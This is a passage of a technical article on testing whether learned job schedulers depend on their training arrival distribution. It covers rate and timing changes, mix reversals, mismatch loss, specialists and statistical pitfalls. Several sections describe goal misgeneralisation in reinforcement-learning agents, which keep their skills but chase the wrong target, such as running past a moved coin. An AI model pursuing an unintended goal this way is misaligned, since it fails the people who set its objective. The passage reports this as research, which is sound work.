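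A second experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows why such a test should include a fixed rule. They changed the distribution of box sizes, keeping the same range as in training, and ran a packing heuristic alongside the learned policy. When small boxes became more common in the first version of the task, the learned policy's utilisation rose from 65.3% to 68.5%. The heuristic's utilisation also rose, from 48.3% to 52.4%, so smaller boxes probably just fill a container more easily.

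### Changing the arrival rate

One option is to vary the arrival rate while keeping the job mix, the job sizes and the general pattern of spacing fixed. The main benchmark in *EWSJF* (2026), a scheduler for requests to a language model, varies the rate of Poisson arrivals from 10 to 40 requests a second, with 80% short requests and 20% long ones.

Changing the arrival rate can expose thresholds that fit only the training load, such as the threshold for using a slow server. It can also expose a policy's reliance on the gaps between job arrivals. Mao and colleagues write that Decima's policy incorporates the distribution of gaps it learned in training.

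Raising the arrival rate both shortens the gaps between arrivals and raises the load. An experimenter can separate the two effects by slowing the server, which raises the load without changing the arrivals. In separate runs on a queue with one server and three job classes, Namkoong and colleagues raised the arrival rates gradually, raised them suddenly, made them cyclical, slowed the service, and combined slower service with rising arrival rates.

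Namkoong and colleagues' learned policy had the lowest average cost under the training distribution, at 1,869, compared with 1,904 for the generalised cμ rule and 2,337 for first come first served. The generalised cμ rule held up better than the learned policy under the changes. They kept the old service rates in that rule after the server slowed, so it used no advance information about the change.

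Another variant doubles both the arrival rate and the server's speed. The load stays the same, and the system goes through the same states in half the time. If the network makes worse decisions than it did at the original speed, its policy depends on absolute durations, perhaps because its inputs are now outside the range it trained on.

### Burstier or periodic timing

A tester can change the timing of arrivals while keeping the average rate, class mix, job sizes and average load fixed. This exposes a policy that relies on the spacing of arrivals, for instance one that learned a pattern of lulls after rushes.

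Fixed rules are also sensitive to timing. In the 80/20 example, quadrupling the variance of the gaps between jobs raises the first-come-first-served wait from 5.0 to roughly 14.6, by Kingman's approximation. Perfectly regular arrivals lower it to about 1.8.

The length of a burst matters too. Suppose the arrival rate alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, spending equal time at each. The average is still 0.5, but the load during the busy spells is 1.44. If each spell lasts 100 time units, about 44 units of unfinished work build up during a busy one. If each lasts one time unit, hardly any backlog builds up. The test description therefore has to give the burst length as well as the average load.

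In *LLM-Based Exogenous World Modeling for Dynamic Scheduling*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took standard factory-scheduling problems, kept the jobs and processing times the same, and released the jobs in four patterns: periodic bursts, a rate that climbs towards the end, a cycle, and a step up halfway through. Before testing, they froze the strategy, which combines a language model's forecast of arrivals with a search over possible decisions. It isn't a reinforcement-learning policy, but this clean test design would work just as well for one.

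They also ran eight fixed rules. In the problems where a job can go to more than one machine, the best fixed rule's lateness penalty was 212 under periodic bursts and 456 under the late climb. The frozen strategy's penalty also rose, from 163 to 258. Some of the difference may come from the averaging, which left out problems where none of the eight rules finished a job late.

The timing tests in *REACH* (2025), a learned scheduler for GPUs, are harder to interpret. The scheduler trained on a workload with distinct phases over a day and ran on uniform, sinusoidal, bursty and Poisson arrivals. It completed 62.33% of tasks under the training pattern and 49.67% under the bursty one. Without a fixed rule's score on the same patterns, we can't tell whether the scheduler made worse decisions under bursty arrivals or whether no scheduler could have handled them. The uniform workload also drew task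 types and priorities uniformly, so it may have changed the mix of tasks as well as their timing.

The most drastic way to change arrival timing is to switch from a batch, in which all jobs are present at the start, to a continuous stream. Mao and colleagues found that when Decima was trained only on batches, it starved large jobs indefinitely under continuous arrivals at higher loads. Putting large jobs last is sensible when the small jobs will eventually run out, but in a continuous stream they may never run out.

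### Shuffling the order

The experimenter can take a recorded sequence and shuffle the gaps between jobs, the job sizes, or both. Every gap and size remains in the data, so the average rate, the mix and the load don't change. Shuffling removes only patterns over time, such as runs of similar jobs, so a policy that relied on them should lose its advantage.

Changing the order of the same jobs can greatly change the mean wait. In one example, jobs arrive every 3 time units, half of size 1 and half of size 4, and the server takes them first come, first served. If the sizes alternate, the mean wait is 0.5. If four long jobs alternate with four short ones, the mean wait is 1.5.

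Yildiz, Rolich and Baiocchi (2025), in *Dispatching Odyssey*, ran this kind of test on three fixed rules for sending jobs to servers, using a log from a Google data center. Round robin takes the servers in turn. Join idle queue picks an idle server if there is one and a random server otherwise. Least work left picks the server with the least unfinished work. They varied the number of servers from 2 to 1,000 while holding total capacity constant and the load at 0.8.

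Shuffling the gaps between jobs had a negligible effect, but shuffling the jobs' demands for processor time significantly changed the results of all three rules. None of these rules learns, so a learned policy whose score changes after a shuffle hasn't necessarily relied on the order.

Yildiz and colleagues also kept the jobs in their original order but removed the very largest ones, which substantially changed the mean response time. They describe the cut as 0.01% of jobs in one place and as everything above the 99.9% quantile, which would be 0.1%, in another. Over the full month of data, the largest 0.1% of jobs used 67.6% of all processor time. Removing that much work without reducing capacity would cut a load of 0.8 to about 0.26, so the experimenter has to reset the capacity after any such change. With job sizes this uneven, two fresh samples from the same distribution can also differ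 a lot, depending on how many huge jobs each contains.

Shuffling can change which fixed rule is best. When Yildiz and colleagues let a job's tasks go to different servers, join idle queue beat least work left over a wide range of server counts. After they shuffled the processor times among tasks, least work left was again the better rule. They think this is because some jobs consist of thousands of large tasks. Least work left spreads these evenly and blocks every server, while join idle queue spreads them unevenly, so some servers free up sooner for small jobs. Comparing a learned policy with only one of these rules could therefore suggest a gain or loss that depends on which rule was chosen.

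### Job types never seen in training

The changes so far can all keep the same job types. Adding a new type extends the support of the distribution, which tests whether the network can handle unfamiliar inputs. A policy can fail on unseen job sizes even if it doesn't depend on the training mix, so a test that reverses the mix should use only types that were reasonably common in training.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by removing 25 of their 125 items at random, training a policy on the other 100 and testing it on all 125. This time they had a specialist for comparison, a policy trained on all 125 items. In the first version of the task, the specialist filled 76.0% of the container and the policy trained on 100 items filled 74.6%, a mismatch loss of 1.4 percentage points. In the third version the loss was 1.3 points. With free rotation, the policy trained on fewer items did slightly better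 than the specialist, 85.6% against 85.3%. A perfect specialist could not do worse than another policy on its own distribution, so differences of this size may partly reflect chance in training.

Even when all the job types appeared in training, the queue can reach unfamiliar states. In the reversal at load 0.8, the average number of long jobs waiting under first-come, first-served rises from 0.5 to 1.4. Recording the queue states in training and testing shows how much they overlap.

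### Searching for a damaging change

Instead of choosing a change by hand, one can ask how small a change would do serious damage. Namkoong and colleagues define the *stability* of a system at a cost threshold $y$ as

$$I_y(P) = \inf_Q \{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[R] \ge y\},$$

where $R$ is the cost of a run and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution $Q$ is from $P$. A larger value means that it takes a bigger change to push the average cost up to $y$. The estimate needs only runs under the training distribution, because the most damaging $Q$ simply gives more weight to the runs that were already expensive. It cannot cover job types outside the training support, for which the divergence is infinite.

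With $y$ at about twice the learned policy's average cost, the generalised cμ rule had a stability of 0.236, the learned policy 0.225 and first come first served 0.108. First come first served did worst even though it has no training distribution. Stability measures how easily the cost can rise, whatever the cause, so it can't replace a swap test for detecting whether a policy has absorbed its training distribution.

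### A procedure for a clean reversal

1. Calculate or estimate whether the best decision differs between the two mixes. In the one-server example it flips when high-value jobs make up 25% of arrivals, and a test that stays on one side of that point has no power.

2. Choose a load and set each mix's arrival rate to that load divided by the mix's mean job size. Keep the sizes within each class, the pattern of spacing, the servers and the length of a run as they were in training. If the rate has to stay fixed instead, check the load first. Reversing an 80/20 mix can multiply it by almost four when one class is much larger than the other.

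3. Freeze the network's weights, along with any running averages that the program uses to rescale inputs. Start every run from the same state. If the network has a memory of recent arrivals, leave it on, because it may be estimating the mix from them.

4. Run the policy on new draws from the training distribution, together with first come first served and any other fixed rules that will serve as references.

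5. Run the same policies on the training mix at the reversed mix's arrival rate. This is the rate-only control.

6. Run them on the reversed mix and add a specialist. Every policy gets the same sequences, so the experimenter can compare scores sequence by sequence. Training several specialists from different random seeds is a sensible precaution. *A Reinforcement Learning Based Backfilling Strategy for HPC Batch Jobs* (2024), which concerns slotting small jobs into gaps in a schedule, reports a case where a policy trained on one job log was beaten on that log by a policy from another.

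7. Repeat step 6 for mixes in between, resetting the rate each time. For the example with sizes 1 and 4, the settings and the fixed rules' waits are as follows.

| Share of short jobs | Arrival rate for load 0.8 | Mean wait, first come first served | Mean wait, short jobs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.500 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 60% | 0.364 | 6.36 | 4.23 |
| 40% | 0.286 | 7.14 | 5.48 |
| 20% | 0.235 | 7.65 | 6.74 |

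*MOSAIC* (2026) reports a sweep of this kind for a system that assigns language models to GPUs. The requests came from two sets of test questions, mixed in five proportions from all of one set to all of the other. The paper compares an assignment fixed at the start with one that the system recalculated for each burst of 400 questions. An optimisation program produced both, so neither was a learned policy, but the recalculated assignment serves as the specialist. Across the sweep, it was 1.32, 1.80, 1.85, 2.45 and 3.13 times as fast as the fixed assignment, so its advantage barely grew between the second and third proportions but grew sharply between the third and fourth.

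Such jumps show where to add more mixes. In the one-server example, a sweep that lowers the share of high-value jobs from 80% to 20% in steps of 20 points would show no mismatch loss until the last mix, so the extra runs belong between 40% and 20%.

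## How to read a fall in performance

There are three reasons a trained scheduler can score worse after the arrival distribution is swapped. The new arrivals may be harder, so that even the best policy for them would score lower. The scheduler may still be making decisions that suited its training arrivals. Or it may be choosing badly in states that were rare in training, such as very long queues. The second cause is the effect of having learned the training distribution, so a swap test has to separate it from the other two.

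One change can involve all three. Suppose a single server handles Poisson arrivals with exponential service times, and the load rises from 0.5 in training to 0.9 in the test. Under first come first served, the average number of jobs in the system rises from 1 to 9, so the arrivals are harder. The share of time with ten or more jobs present rises from 0.1% to 35%, so for about a third of the test the network faces states that almost never occurred in training. Any threshold it learned at load 0.5 may also be wrong at 0.9.

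### Splitting the fall in two

Comparing the policy with a specialist takes care of the harder arrivals. Let $\pi_P$ be the policy trained on the arrivals $P$, and $\pi_Q$ the specialist for the test arrivals $Q$. Subtracting the specialist's score and adding it back gives

$$J_P(\pi_P) - J_Q(\pi_P) = \big[J_P(\pi_P) - J_Q(\pi_Q)\big] + \big[J_Q(\pi_Q) - J_Q(\pi_P)\big].$$

The left side is the generalisation gap. The first bracket compares two policies, each on the arrivals it was trained on. If both are as good as they can be, it measures how much lower the best achievable performance is under the new arrivals. The second bracket is the mismatch loss. The equation holds for any two policies because $J_Q(\pi_Q)$ cancels, but if either policy trained poorly, the first bracket no longer measures only the difference in achievable performance.

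In the one-server example, the best policy refuses low-value jobs when 80% of arrivals are high-value and accepts them when 20% are. The split for this example is as follows:

| Share of high-value jobs, training → test | Fall in score | Fall in the best possible score | Mismatch loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% → 40% | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0 |
| 80% → 20% | 0.989 | 0.913 | 0.076 |
| 20% → 80% | −0.800 | −0.913 | 0.113 |

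In the middle row, about 92% of the fall comes from the shortage of high-value jobs, not from the policy. In the last row, the gap alone is misleading. A policy trained at 20% and moved to 80% earns 0.800 more than before, but its mismatch loss is larger than that of a policy moved from 80% to 20%. It keeps accepting low-value jobs when it should refuse them, and the rise in earnings hides this.

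The published measure closest to mismatch loss is *expected regret*. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define it as how far a policy's expected score falls below that of an optimal policy. They calculate it for each level, meaning one configuration of the environment, and average over levels. For a scheduler, how regret relates to mismatch loss depends on what counts as a level. If a level is an arrival distribution, regret equals the mismatch loss against a perfect specialist. If it is a single arrival sequence, the optimal policy for that level knows every future arrival. It could refuse a low-value job only when a high-value one is about to arrive, which no real scheduler can do, so even a perfect specialist would show regret.

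### The training-by-test table

A fuller test is to train one policy on each distribution and run every policy on every distribution. The table below shows the results for the one-server example, along with those of two distribution-agnostic rules.

| Policy | Test at 80% high-value | Test at 20% high-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at 80% (refuses low-value jobs) | 1.846 | 0.857 |
| Trained at 20% (accepts everything) | 1.733 | 0.933 |
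| Accept every high-value job and a random half of the low-value jobs | 1.786 | 0.909 |
| Accept a random half of all jobs | 1.300 | 0.700 |

Scores fall from left to right in every row, even for the two fixed rules, so the useful comparisons are between policies in the same column. Each specialist should have the best score in its own column, as both do here. If one doesn't, something went wrong in training or the runs were too short.

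Comparing both specialists in both columns also helps when one policy is worse everywhere. Suppose the training run at 20% had gone badly and its policy scored 0.1 lower in both columns, at 1.633 and 0.833. In the right-hand column it would then score below the policy trained at 80%, giving a measured mismatch loss of −0.024. In the left-hand column, the measured loss would be 0.213 instead of 0.113. The two losses would still add up to 0.189 because the constant shortfall cancels. A clearly positive sum is therefore decent evidence that the training distribution matters, even when one specialist is weak. In practice the cancellation is only approximate, because poor training rarely lowers both scores by exactly the same amount.

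Fixed rules take little compute and can't be undertrained. They also give a lower bound on the mismatch loss. The best policy for the test arrivals does at least as well as any fixed rule, so if a fixed rule beats the network, the true mismatch loss is at least the rule's lead. In the right-hand column, for example, accepting half of the low-value jobs beats the network trained at 80% by 0.052, and the true loss is 0.076.

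A network can beat a fixed rule and still lose performance to mismatch. In the same column, the network beats the rule that accepts half of all jobs by 0.157, but its mismatch loss is still 0.076. An experimenter who ran only that comparison might report that the network coped well. A fixed rule can also suit one distribution better than another. The rule that accepts half of the low-value jobs is 0.060 behind the specialist at 80% and only 0.024 behind at 20%, so part of its improvement relative to the network comes from the rule fitting better at 20%, not from the network doing worse.

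### Comparing decisions in the same state

An outdated expectation and an unfamiliar state both lower the score relative to the specialist's, so the split cannot separate them. To tell them apart, the experimenter compares the network's action in a state that was common in training with the best action under each set of arrivals. If the network takes the action that was best in training but no longer is, it is acting on an outdated expectation. If it chooses well in common states and badly in rare ones, unfamiliarity is the more likely cause.

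In the one-server example, the network refuses low-value jobs even when the server is idle. When 80% of jobs are high-value, as in training, a network with this policy encounters a low-value job and an idle server about 77,000 times in a million arrivals. Unfamiliarity with that state therefore can't explain why the network still refuses low-value jobs when only 20% of jobs are high-value.

It is also possible to check whether such decisions account for the whole mismatch loss. For any policy and any specialist,

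$$J_Q(\pi_Q) - J_Q(\pi_P) = \sum_s d(s)\,\ell(s),$$

where $d(s)$ is how often per unit of time $\pi_P$ has to decide in state $s$ during the test. The term $\ell(s)$ is the average loss from taking $\pi_P$'s action once in that state and following the specialist afterwards, compared with following the specialist from the start. In the example, accepting a low-value job earns 1 and occupies the server for one unit of time, in which the specialist would otherwise have earned 0.933. Each refusal therefore costs 0.067. At 20% high-value jobs the network refuses 1.143 jobs per unit of time, and $1.143 \times 0.067 = 0.076$. So the entire mismatch loss comes from a state that the network knew well.

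For a large system, an experimenter can estimate this sum by restarting simulations from recorded states, then sort the states by how often they occurred in training. But bad decisions in familiar states can lead to unfamiliar ones. For example, a network that learned at light load to leave a slow server idle will let long queues build up at heavy load, and may then handle those queues badly too. To check for this, the experimenter can also record which states the specialist visits on the same arrivals. If long queues are rare under the specialist, the network's own earlier decisions probably caused them.

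A refusal at 20% doesn't prove that the training mix caused it, since a network that had learned to always refuse low-value jobs for some unrelated reason would do the same. Comparing it with the second specialist, which has the same design and training budget but was trained at 20%, shows whether it did. If the second specialist accepts the job in the identical state, the training mix caused the refusal. If both networks refuse, the refusal has another cause.

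Testing a network that remembers recent arrivals takes one more step, because the history is part of the state. The experimenter can present the same idle server and low-value job after mostly high-value arrivals, and then after mostly low-value ones. A network that estimates the mix should decide differently in the two cases. Both histories should be ones that training could plausibly have produced, because otherwise the network may be responding to an unfamiliar history rather than to the mix.

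### Games with altered states

Probes of this kind have mostly been run on video games. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) used the Atari game Amidar, in which a player earns points by walking along the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They rebuilt the game so that they could change single details of a position. They sorted positions into those the trained agent reaches in its own play, those another player could reach, and those no play from the usual start can produce.

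The experiment kept the rules of the game, so a position that was good before was still good. This makes it a fairly clean test of the effect of unfamiliarity. In one case, filling in a single line segment before the start cut the agent's reward by a factor of about ten, even though it left the agent at least as close to finishing the level. The worst results came from filling in one to four segments and from moving the player's starting place. The agent then mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had completed a single segment.

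Witty and colleagues also trained a separate specialist agent on each altered version. The specialist for filled-in segments reached 77% of the original agent's normal reward, and the one for a random starting place reached 90%. Greater difficulty can therefore explain losses of at most 23% and 10%, and the original agent's losses were far larger.

The agent did worst in the altered positions where the network's internal activations were furthest from those in training. The network also consistently predicted more reward than it got in altered positions. This gap between predicted and actual reward is a less useful measure for a scheduler, because a network trained at 80% high-value jobs would predict an income of 1.846 and earn 0.857 at 20%, without ever leaving familiar states.

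If unfamiliar states cause the fall in performance, training in more states should help. Agents that began each training game with 50 random moves scored almost twice as much as the standard agent in the altered positions. *Explore-Go* (2024) gives a reason to expect this, arguing that a policy that performs well in more of the reachable states is less likely to rely on correlations that hold only in training. A scheduler can be tested the same way by retraining it on the same arrival distribution but starting each run with random queue lengths. If the mismatch loss disappears, unfamiliar queues were causing it, and if it remains, an outdated expectation about arrivals is the better explanation.

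Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, dealt with difficulty differently, by making the games easier. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, but they froze it whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. The agents had learned to infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, so they returned fewer balls even though the opponent was weaker. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the network would not have revealed this dependence, because they had highlighted the ball and both paddles.

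Across 17 games, with one to four changes each, every type of agent did significantly worse on the changed versions. To check that the changes didn't make the games harder, Blüml and colleagues had 128 people play 15 of the games, first in the original version and then in a changed one. They report that people, unlike the agents, kept up their scores. The comparison favours the people somewhat, because they had 15 minutes on the changed version and could learn as they played, while the agents' weights stayed fixed, but it still rules out harder games as the explanation. A similar test for queueing would lower the load by sending fewer of the same jobs with the same pattern of spacing. If a network's average wait then goes up, harder arrivals can hardly be the reason.

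Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, trained agents on a simulated company network with five sets of network addresses and tested them on a sixth, changing nothing else. Besides win rates, they compared how often each agent took each kind of action, to find where it went wrong. For a scheduler, the equivalent would be counting how often it refuses jobs or uses the slow server.

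### Moving the coin in CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level, avoiding monsters and pits, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places at test time, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

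The agents still dodged monsters and cleared pits, so they remained competent. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than what the reward was for. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. This distinction is similar to the one between an outdated expectation and an unfamiliar state.

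Success rates alone can be misleading, because an agent can often reach a goal without pursuing it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. They also ran a fixed rule that ignores the coin and picks at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels by bumping into it. They think the remaining 3.63 points may come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. The agent's behaviour supports this, since it would jump up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

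The researchers' main purpose was to present their company's training method. The agent trained with it got 71.70%, after one piece of human feedback about the goal and further practice on levels with moved coins. At least 71.70% was therefore achievable, so the standard agent's mismatch loss was at least 12.6 points.

Langosco and colleagues then probed matched states using the *critic*, a second network in their training method that estimates how much reward is still to come. They showed it 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The coin made no significant difference at any stage, but being near the end of the level raised the estimate a great deal. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic and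 the policy had come to depend on different things, so probing a scheduler's value estimates can't replace examining its decisions.

Another of their games comes closer to reversing a class mix. In *Keys and Chests*, the agent collects keys in a maze and earns a reward for each chest it unlocks. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. This had made sense in training, when keys were scarce. The reward also fell sharply, but the detours are better evidence that the policy depends on its training distribution, because any policy may take longer to find scarce chests.

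A mismatch loss in CoinRun shows that training produced the wrong one of several policies that were equally good in training, whereas in scheduling it may only show that the policy lacked information. The coin in CoinRun is on the screen, so a policy that heads for it would have been best in both training and the test. A scheduler without memory cannot see the class mix, and in the one-server example no such scheduler can be best at both 80% and 20%, however well it trains.

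Later experiments tested how much variety in training prevents the failure. In the CoinRun experiments of Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels was enough for a large improvement. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents learned to find the coin anywhere when it was spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of informative training levels from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games. With standard training, agents needed about 10% to avoid the failure in two of the games, including a version of *Keys and Chests*, and about 1% in the third. Below those shares, they still did well on the ordinary levels and competently pursued the wrong target on the informative ones, so lack of skill doesn't explain the fall.

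The same study includes a good example of a matched probe. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one trained agent from each training setup, kept the maze's walls and the agent's starting position fixed, and moved only the cheese the agent was supposed to find, over 122 positions. This let them map where each agent succeeds. A scheduling experimenter could draw a similar map by fixing the waiting jobs and varying one queue length at a time.

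*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) used CoinRun to study whether an agent can avoid goal misgeneralization by asking an expert for help in unusual situations. This may work when a coin appears in a strange place, but it seems less promising for a scheduler whose policy depends on the mix of job classes in its training data, because an idle server and a low-value job don't look unusual.

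The most recent of these studies suggests that earlier stages of training matter too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find a particular coloured shape in mazes, most of them with a second stage in which the target changed. Each agent then chose between two objects in 276 pairings, most of which it had never seen. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object for each agent predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of pairings left out of the fitting. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the outcome considerably. If schedulers behave similarly, one trained on an old workload and then on a new one may keep making decisions that suit only the old one, so the experimenter should record both workloads.

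### Getting reliable numbers from queues

A mismatch loss is a difference between two noisy averages, and queues are noisier than most games. The simplest way to reduce the noise is to give every policy identical arrival streams. In the one-server example at 20% high-value jobs, this cuts the run length needed from roughly 1,800 time units to about 1,000, provided that each job's duration is the same under every policy. The simulator must therefore draw a job's duration when the job arrives. If it waits until service begins, the same job can get different durations in the two runs once the policies disagree. Wigmore and colleagues partly followed this practice by using the same three random seeds to evaluate two network designs trained on a single queueing system.

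Longer test runs don't reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between training runs. Suppose that networks trained in the same way from different random seeds vary in score with a standard deviation of 0.05. With three networks in each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.041 even if each test runs forever, so a mismatch loss of 0.076 is less than two standard errors. With ten in each group, the standard error is 0.022. The number of trained networks is therefore the sample size that matters for a claim about a training method. Armstrong and colleagues used 50,000 levels, so the 3.63-point difference they found in CoinRun is far larger than chance would explain for the one agent they trained, but we can't tell from it how much a second agent would differ. Blüml and colleagues used three trained agents of each kind with 30 games each, and Wigmore and colleagues trained one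 network of each design for their test on unseen queueing systems.

Waiting times within a run are also strongly correlated, since a customer who waits a long time usually stands in front of another who does. For a single server with Poisson arrivals and exponential service, the variance of the average wait over many customers is larger than it would be for independent waits by the factor

$$\frac{2 + 5\rho - 4\rho^2 + \rho^3}{(2-\rho)(1-\rho)^2},$$

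where $\rho$ is the load. This is about 82 at load 0.8 and 363 at load 0.9. An average over 10,000 customers at load 0.8 is then about as precise as an average over 120 independent ones. Somebody who treated the waits as independent would report a standard error of 0.05 on a mean wait of 4 service times, when the true figure is 0.44. The simplest remedy is to run many separate simulations, discard the start of each if steady conditions are what matters, and count each simulation's average as one observation.

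Heavy-tailed job sizes, where a few enormous jobs make up much of the work, can make mean waits unreliable even in long runs. If the mean squared job size is infinite, so is the mean wait under first come first served, and the measured average grows without limit as the run gets longer. If the mean squared size is finite but the mean cubed size is infinite, the mean wait is finite but the variance of the waits is infinite, so the usual standard errors are invalid. An experimenter can cap job sizes at a stated limit or compare medians and other percentiles.

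Blüml and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the scores. This is reasonable for games, where one lucky run can distort an average. With queues, the worst quarter may contain the runs in which the policy failed to keep the queues stable, so it is better to report those runs separately than to drop them.

If a policy fails to keep a queue stable, that queue has no finite long-run average length. In the earlier example with two servers, the cμ rule left server 2 only 72% of its time for a class that needed 90%, so that class's queue grows by 0.18 jobs per unit of time. Its average length is about 900 in a run of 10,000 time units and 9,000 in a run of 100,000. Any mismatch loss computed from such a run therefore depends on the run length the experimenter chose.

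Wigmore and colleagues tested a standard neural network on 95 unseen scheduling systems. They divided its cost in each system by the cost of MaxWeight, the rule based on queue lengths and service rates. The average ratio was 33.7, with a standard deviation of 94.1. When they dropped the 19 systems where the ratio exceeded 5, the average fell to 1.20. Neither average describes the network well, because the first depends on the length of the runs (50,000 steps) and the second leaves out the fifth of the systems where the network did worst. It is more informative to report that the network seems to have failed to keep queues stable in up to 19 of the 95 systems, and that its cost averaged 20% more than MaxWeight's in the rest. For the unstable systems, the queue's growth rate is a better measure than its average length because it doesn't depend on how long the run lasts.

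Undertrained specialists cause a different error, which more data will not average out. The measured mismatch loss is too small by however much the specialist falls short of the best possible score. In the experiments of Witty and colleagues, the agent trained with some of Amidar's enemies removed reached only 14% of the original agent's normal reward. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so the training probably failed, and almost any other agent would look good compared with this one.

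Using the best observed score in place of a specialist has a similar weakness. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a training method that looks for levels with high regret. In *Keys and Chests*, agents rarely got a high score by chance on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the best possible score there and picked the wrong levels. One version did worse than training on random levels. A version that calculated the true maximum for each level did much better.

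When a system is too large for an exact solution, the specialist should have at least as much training as the network under test, and should beat every fixed rule on the arrival distribution it was trained on. If there are several specialists, picking the one with the highest test score favours one that was lucky on the test sequences. Choosing the specialist on one set of arrival sequences and scoring it on another removes that bias.

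## What tests of learned schedulers have found

Few published tests of learned schedulers make all the comparisons needed to interpret a drop in performance. Three older tests, of Decima, a bin-packing benchmark from Amazon, and *RLScheduler*, come closest. Each trained the same kind of network on several workloads, so a policy trained on one workload could be compared on another with a policy trained for it. More recent tests mostly compare the learned policy with fixed rules.

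### Changes in the rate and timing of arrivals

Decima schedules data-processing jobs whose stages depend on one another. It decides which stage runs next and how many executors (the processes that carry out a job's tasks) each job gets. Mao and colleagues sent 1,000 jobs to a cluster with 50 executors. The jobs came in six sizes and arrived as a Poisson process with an average gap of 45 seconds, for a load of about 85%. To see how much the training arrival rate mattered, they trained networks at average gaps between 42 and 75 seconds and tested them at 45.

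| Scheduler | Mean completion time, 45-second test | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Decima, trained at 45 seconds | 65.4 s | ±28.7 |
| Decima, trained on a range of gaps, average gap given as an input | 76.6 s | ±33.4 |
| Decima, trained on a range of gaps | 82.3 s | ±31.2 |
| Best tuned heuristic | 91.2 s | ±23.5 |
| Decima, trained at 75 seconds | 104.8 s | ±37.6 |

The network trained at 75 seconds took 39.4 seconds longer per job than the specialist, a mismatch loss of 60%. The kinds of job were the same, so the difference comes from the arrival rate. But the faster arrivals in the test also raised the load, from about 51% in training to 85%. In the simple single-server queue described earlier, ten or more jobs are present 0.1% of the time at the lower load and 20% of the time at the higher one. Decima's cluster is more complicated, but long backlogs must have been much rarer in training at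 75 seconds.

The loss therefore has two plausible causes. The network may have given large jobs too many executors because it was trained with long gaps between jobs, when doing so does little harm. It may also have handled unfamiliar backlogs badly. Mao and colleagues favour the first explanation, but completion times alone can't separate the two. Testing a network trained at 45 seconds on arrivals at 75 seconds would help. Its training would have included both long and short queues, so if it did badly, unfamiliar backlogs would be an unlikely reason.

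The heuristic's 13.6-second lead over the network trained at 75 seconds should also be read with caution, because the heuristic's one adjustable parameter was fitted to the test arrivals. The heuristic gives each job a share of the executors proportional to the job's total work raised to a power $\alpha$. Mao and colleagues tried 41 values of $\alpha$ between −2 and 2 and kept the best one for the experiment. A fairer comparison would choose $\alpha$ at 75 seconds and then run the heuristic at 45. The heuristic is still a strong reference, since it was the only baseline rule that could keep up with the arrivals at this load.

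Training on the whole range of gaps cut the loss to 16.9 seconds, but that training included the test condition, so the result doesn't show how the policy handles an unfamiliar one. Giving the network the average gap as an input cut the loss further, to 11.2 seconds. A perfect policy with that input could match the specialist at every gap, so the remaining loss presumably comes from imperfect training or chance.

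Chance could have affected these results considerably. If the spreads in the table are standard deviations across independent runs, the 39.4-second loss would be 2.6 standard errors with ten runs per scheduler. The 5.7-second benefit from adding the gap as an input would need about 260 runs per scheduler to reach two standard errors.

The batch-trained version of Decima gives better evidence of a policy acting as if its training arrivals still applied, because we can see which decision carried over. It kept postponing large jobs when jobs arrived continuously. It did worse than the tuned heuristic only at loads above 65%, so a test of the same network at 60% would have found no such deficit.

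*REACH* tests its GPU scheduler on four new arrival patterns. The completion rate was highest on the training pattern, at 62.33%, and lowest on bursty arrivals, at 49.67%. The paper infers from these rates that the scheduling logic is "not overfitted to a specific traffic type", but an overfitted scheduler would also be expected to do best on its training pattern.

The tests on new arrival patterns included no schedulers trained on those patterns, and the fixed rules ran only in other experiments, on the training pattern. With 1,000 tasks arriving in the training pattern, *REACH* completed 57.7% and a greedy rule that always picks the most powerful GPUs completed 49.2%. That lead of 8.5 percentage points is smaller than the 12.7 points *REACH* lost between the training pattern and the bursty one. *REACH* would therefore lose its lead under bursty arrivals if the greedy rule's completion rate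 stayed the same, but keep it if that rate fell as much as its own.

The deadline figures are inconclusive. Over 98.5% of the tasks that *REACH* completed under the new patterns met their deadlines, but this measure excludes tasks it never completed, so a scheduler can score well by failing to finish its hardest tasks. Counting all tasks, between 38% and 51% missed their deadlines across the workloads.

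### Changes in the mix

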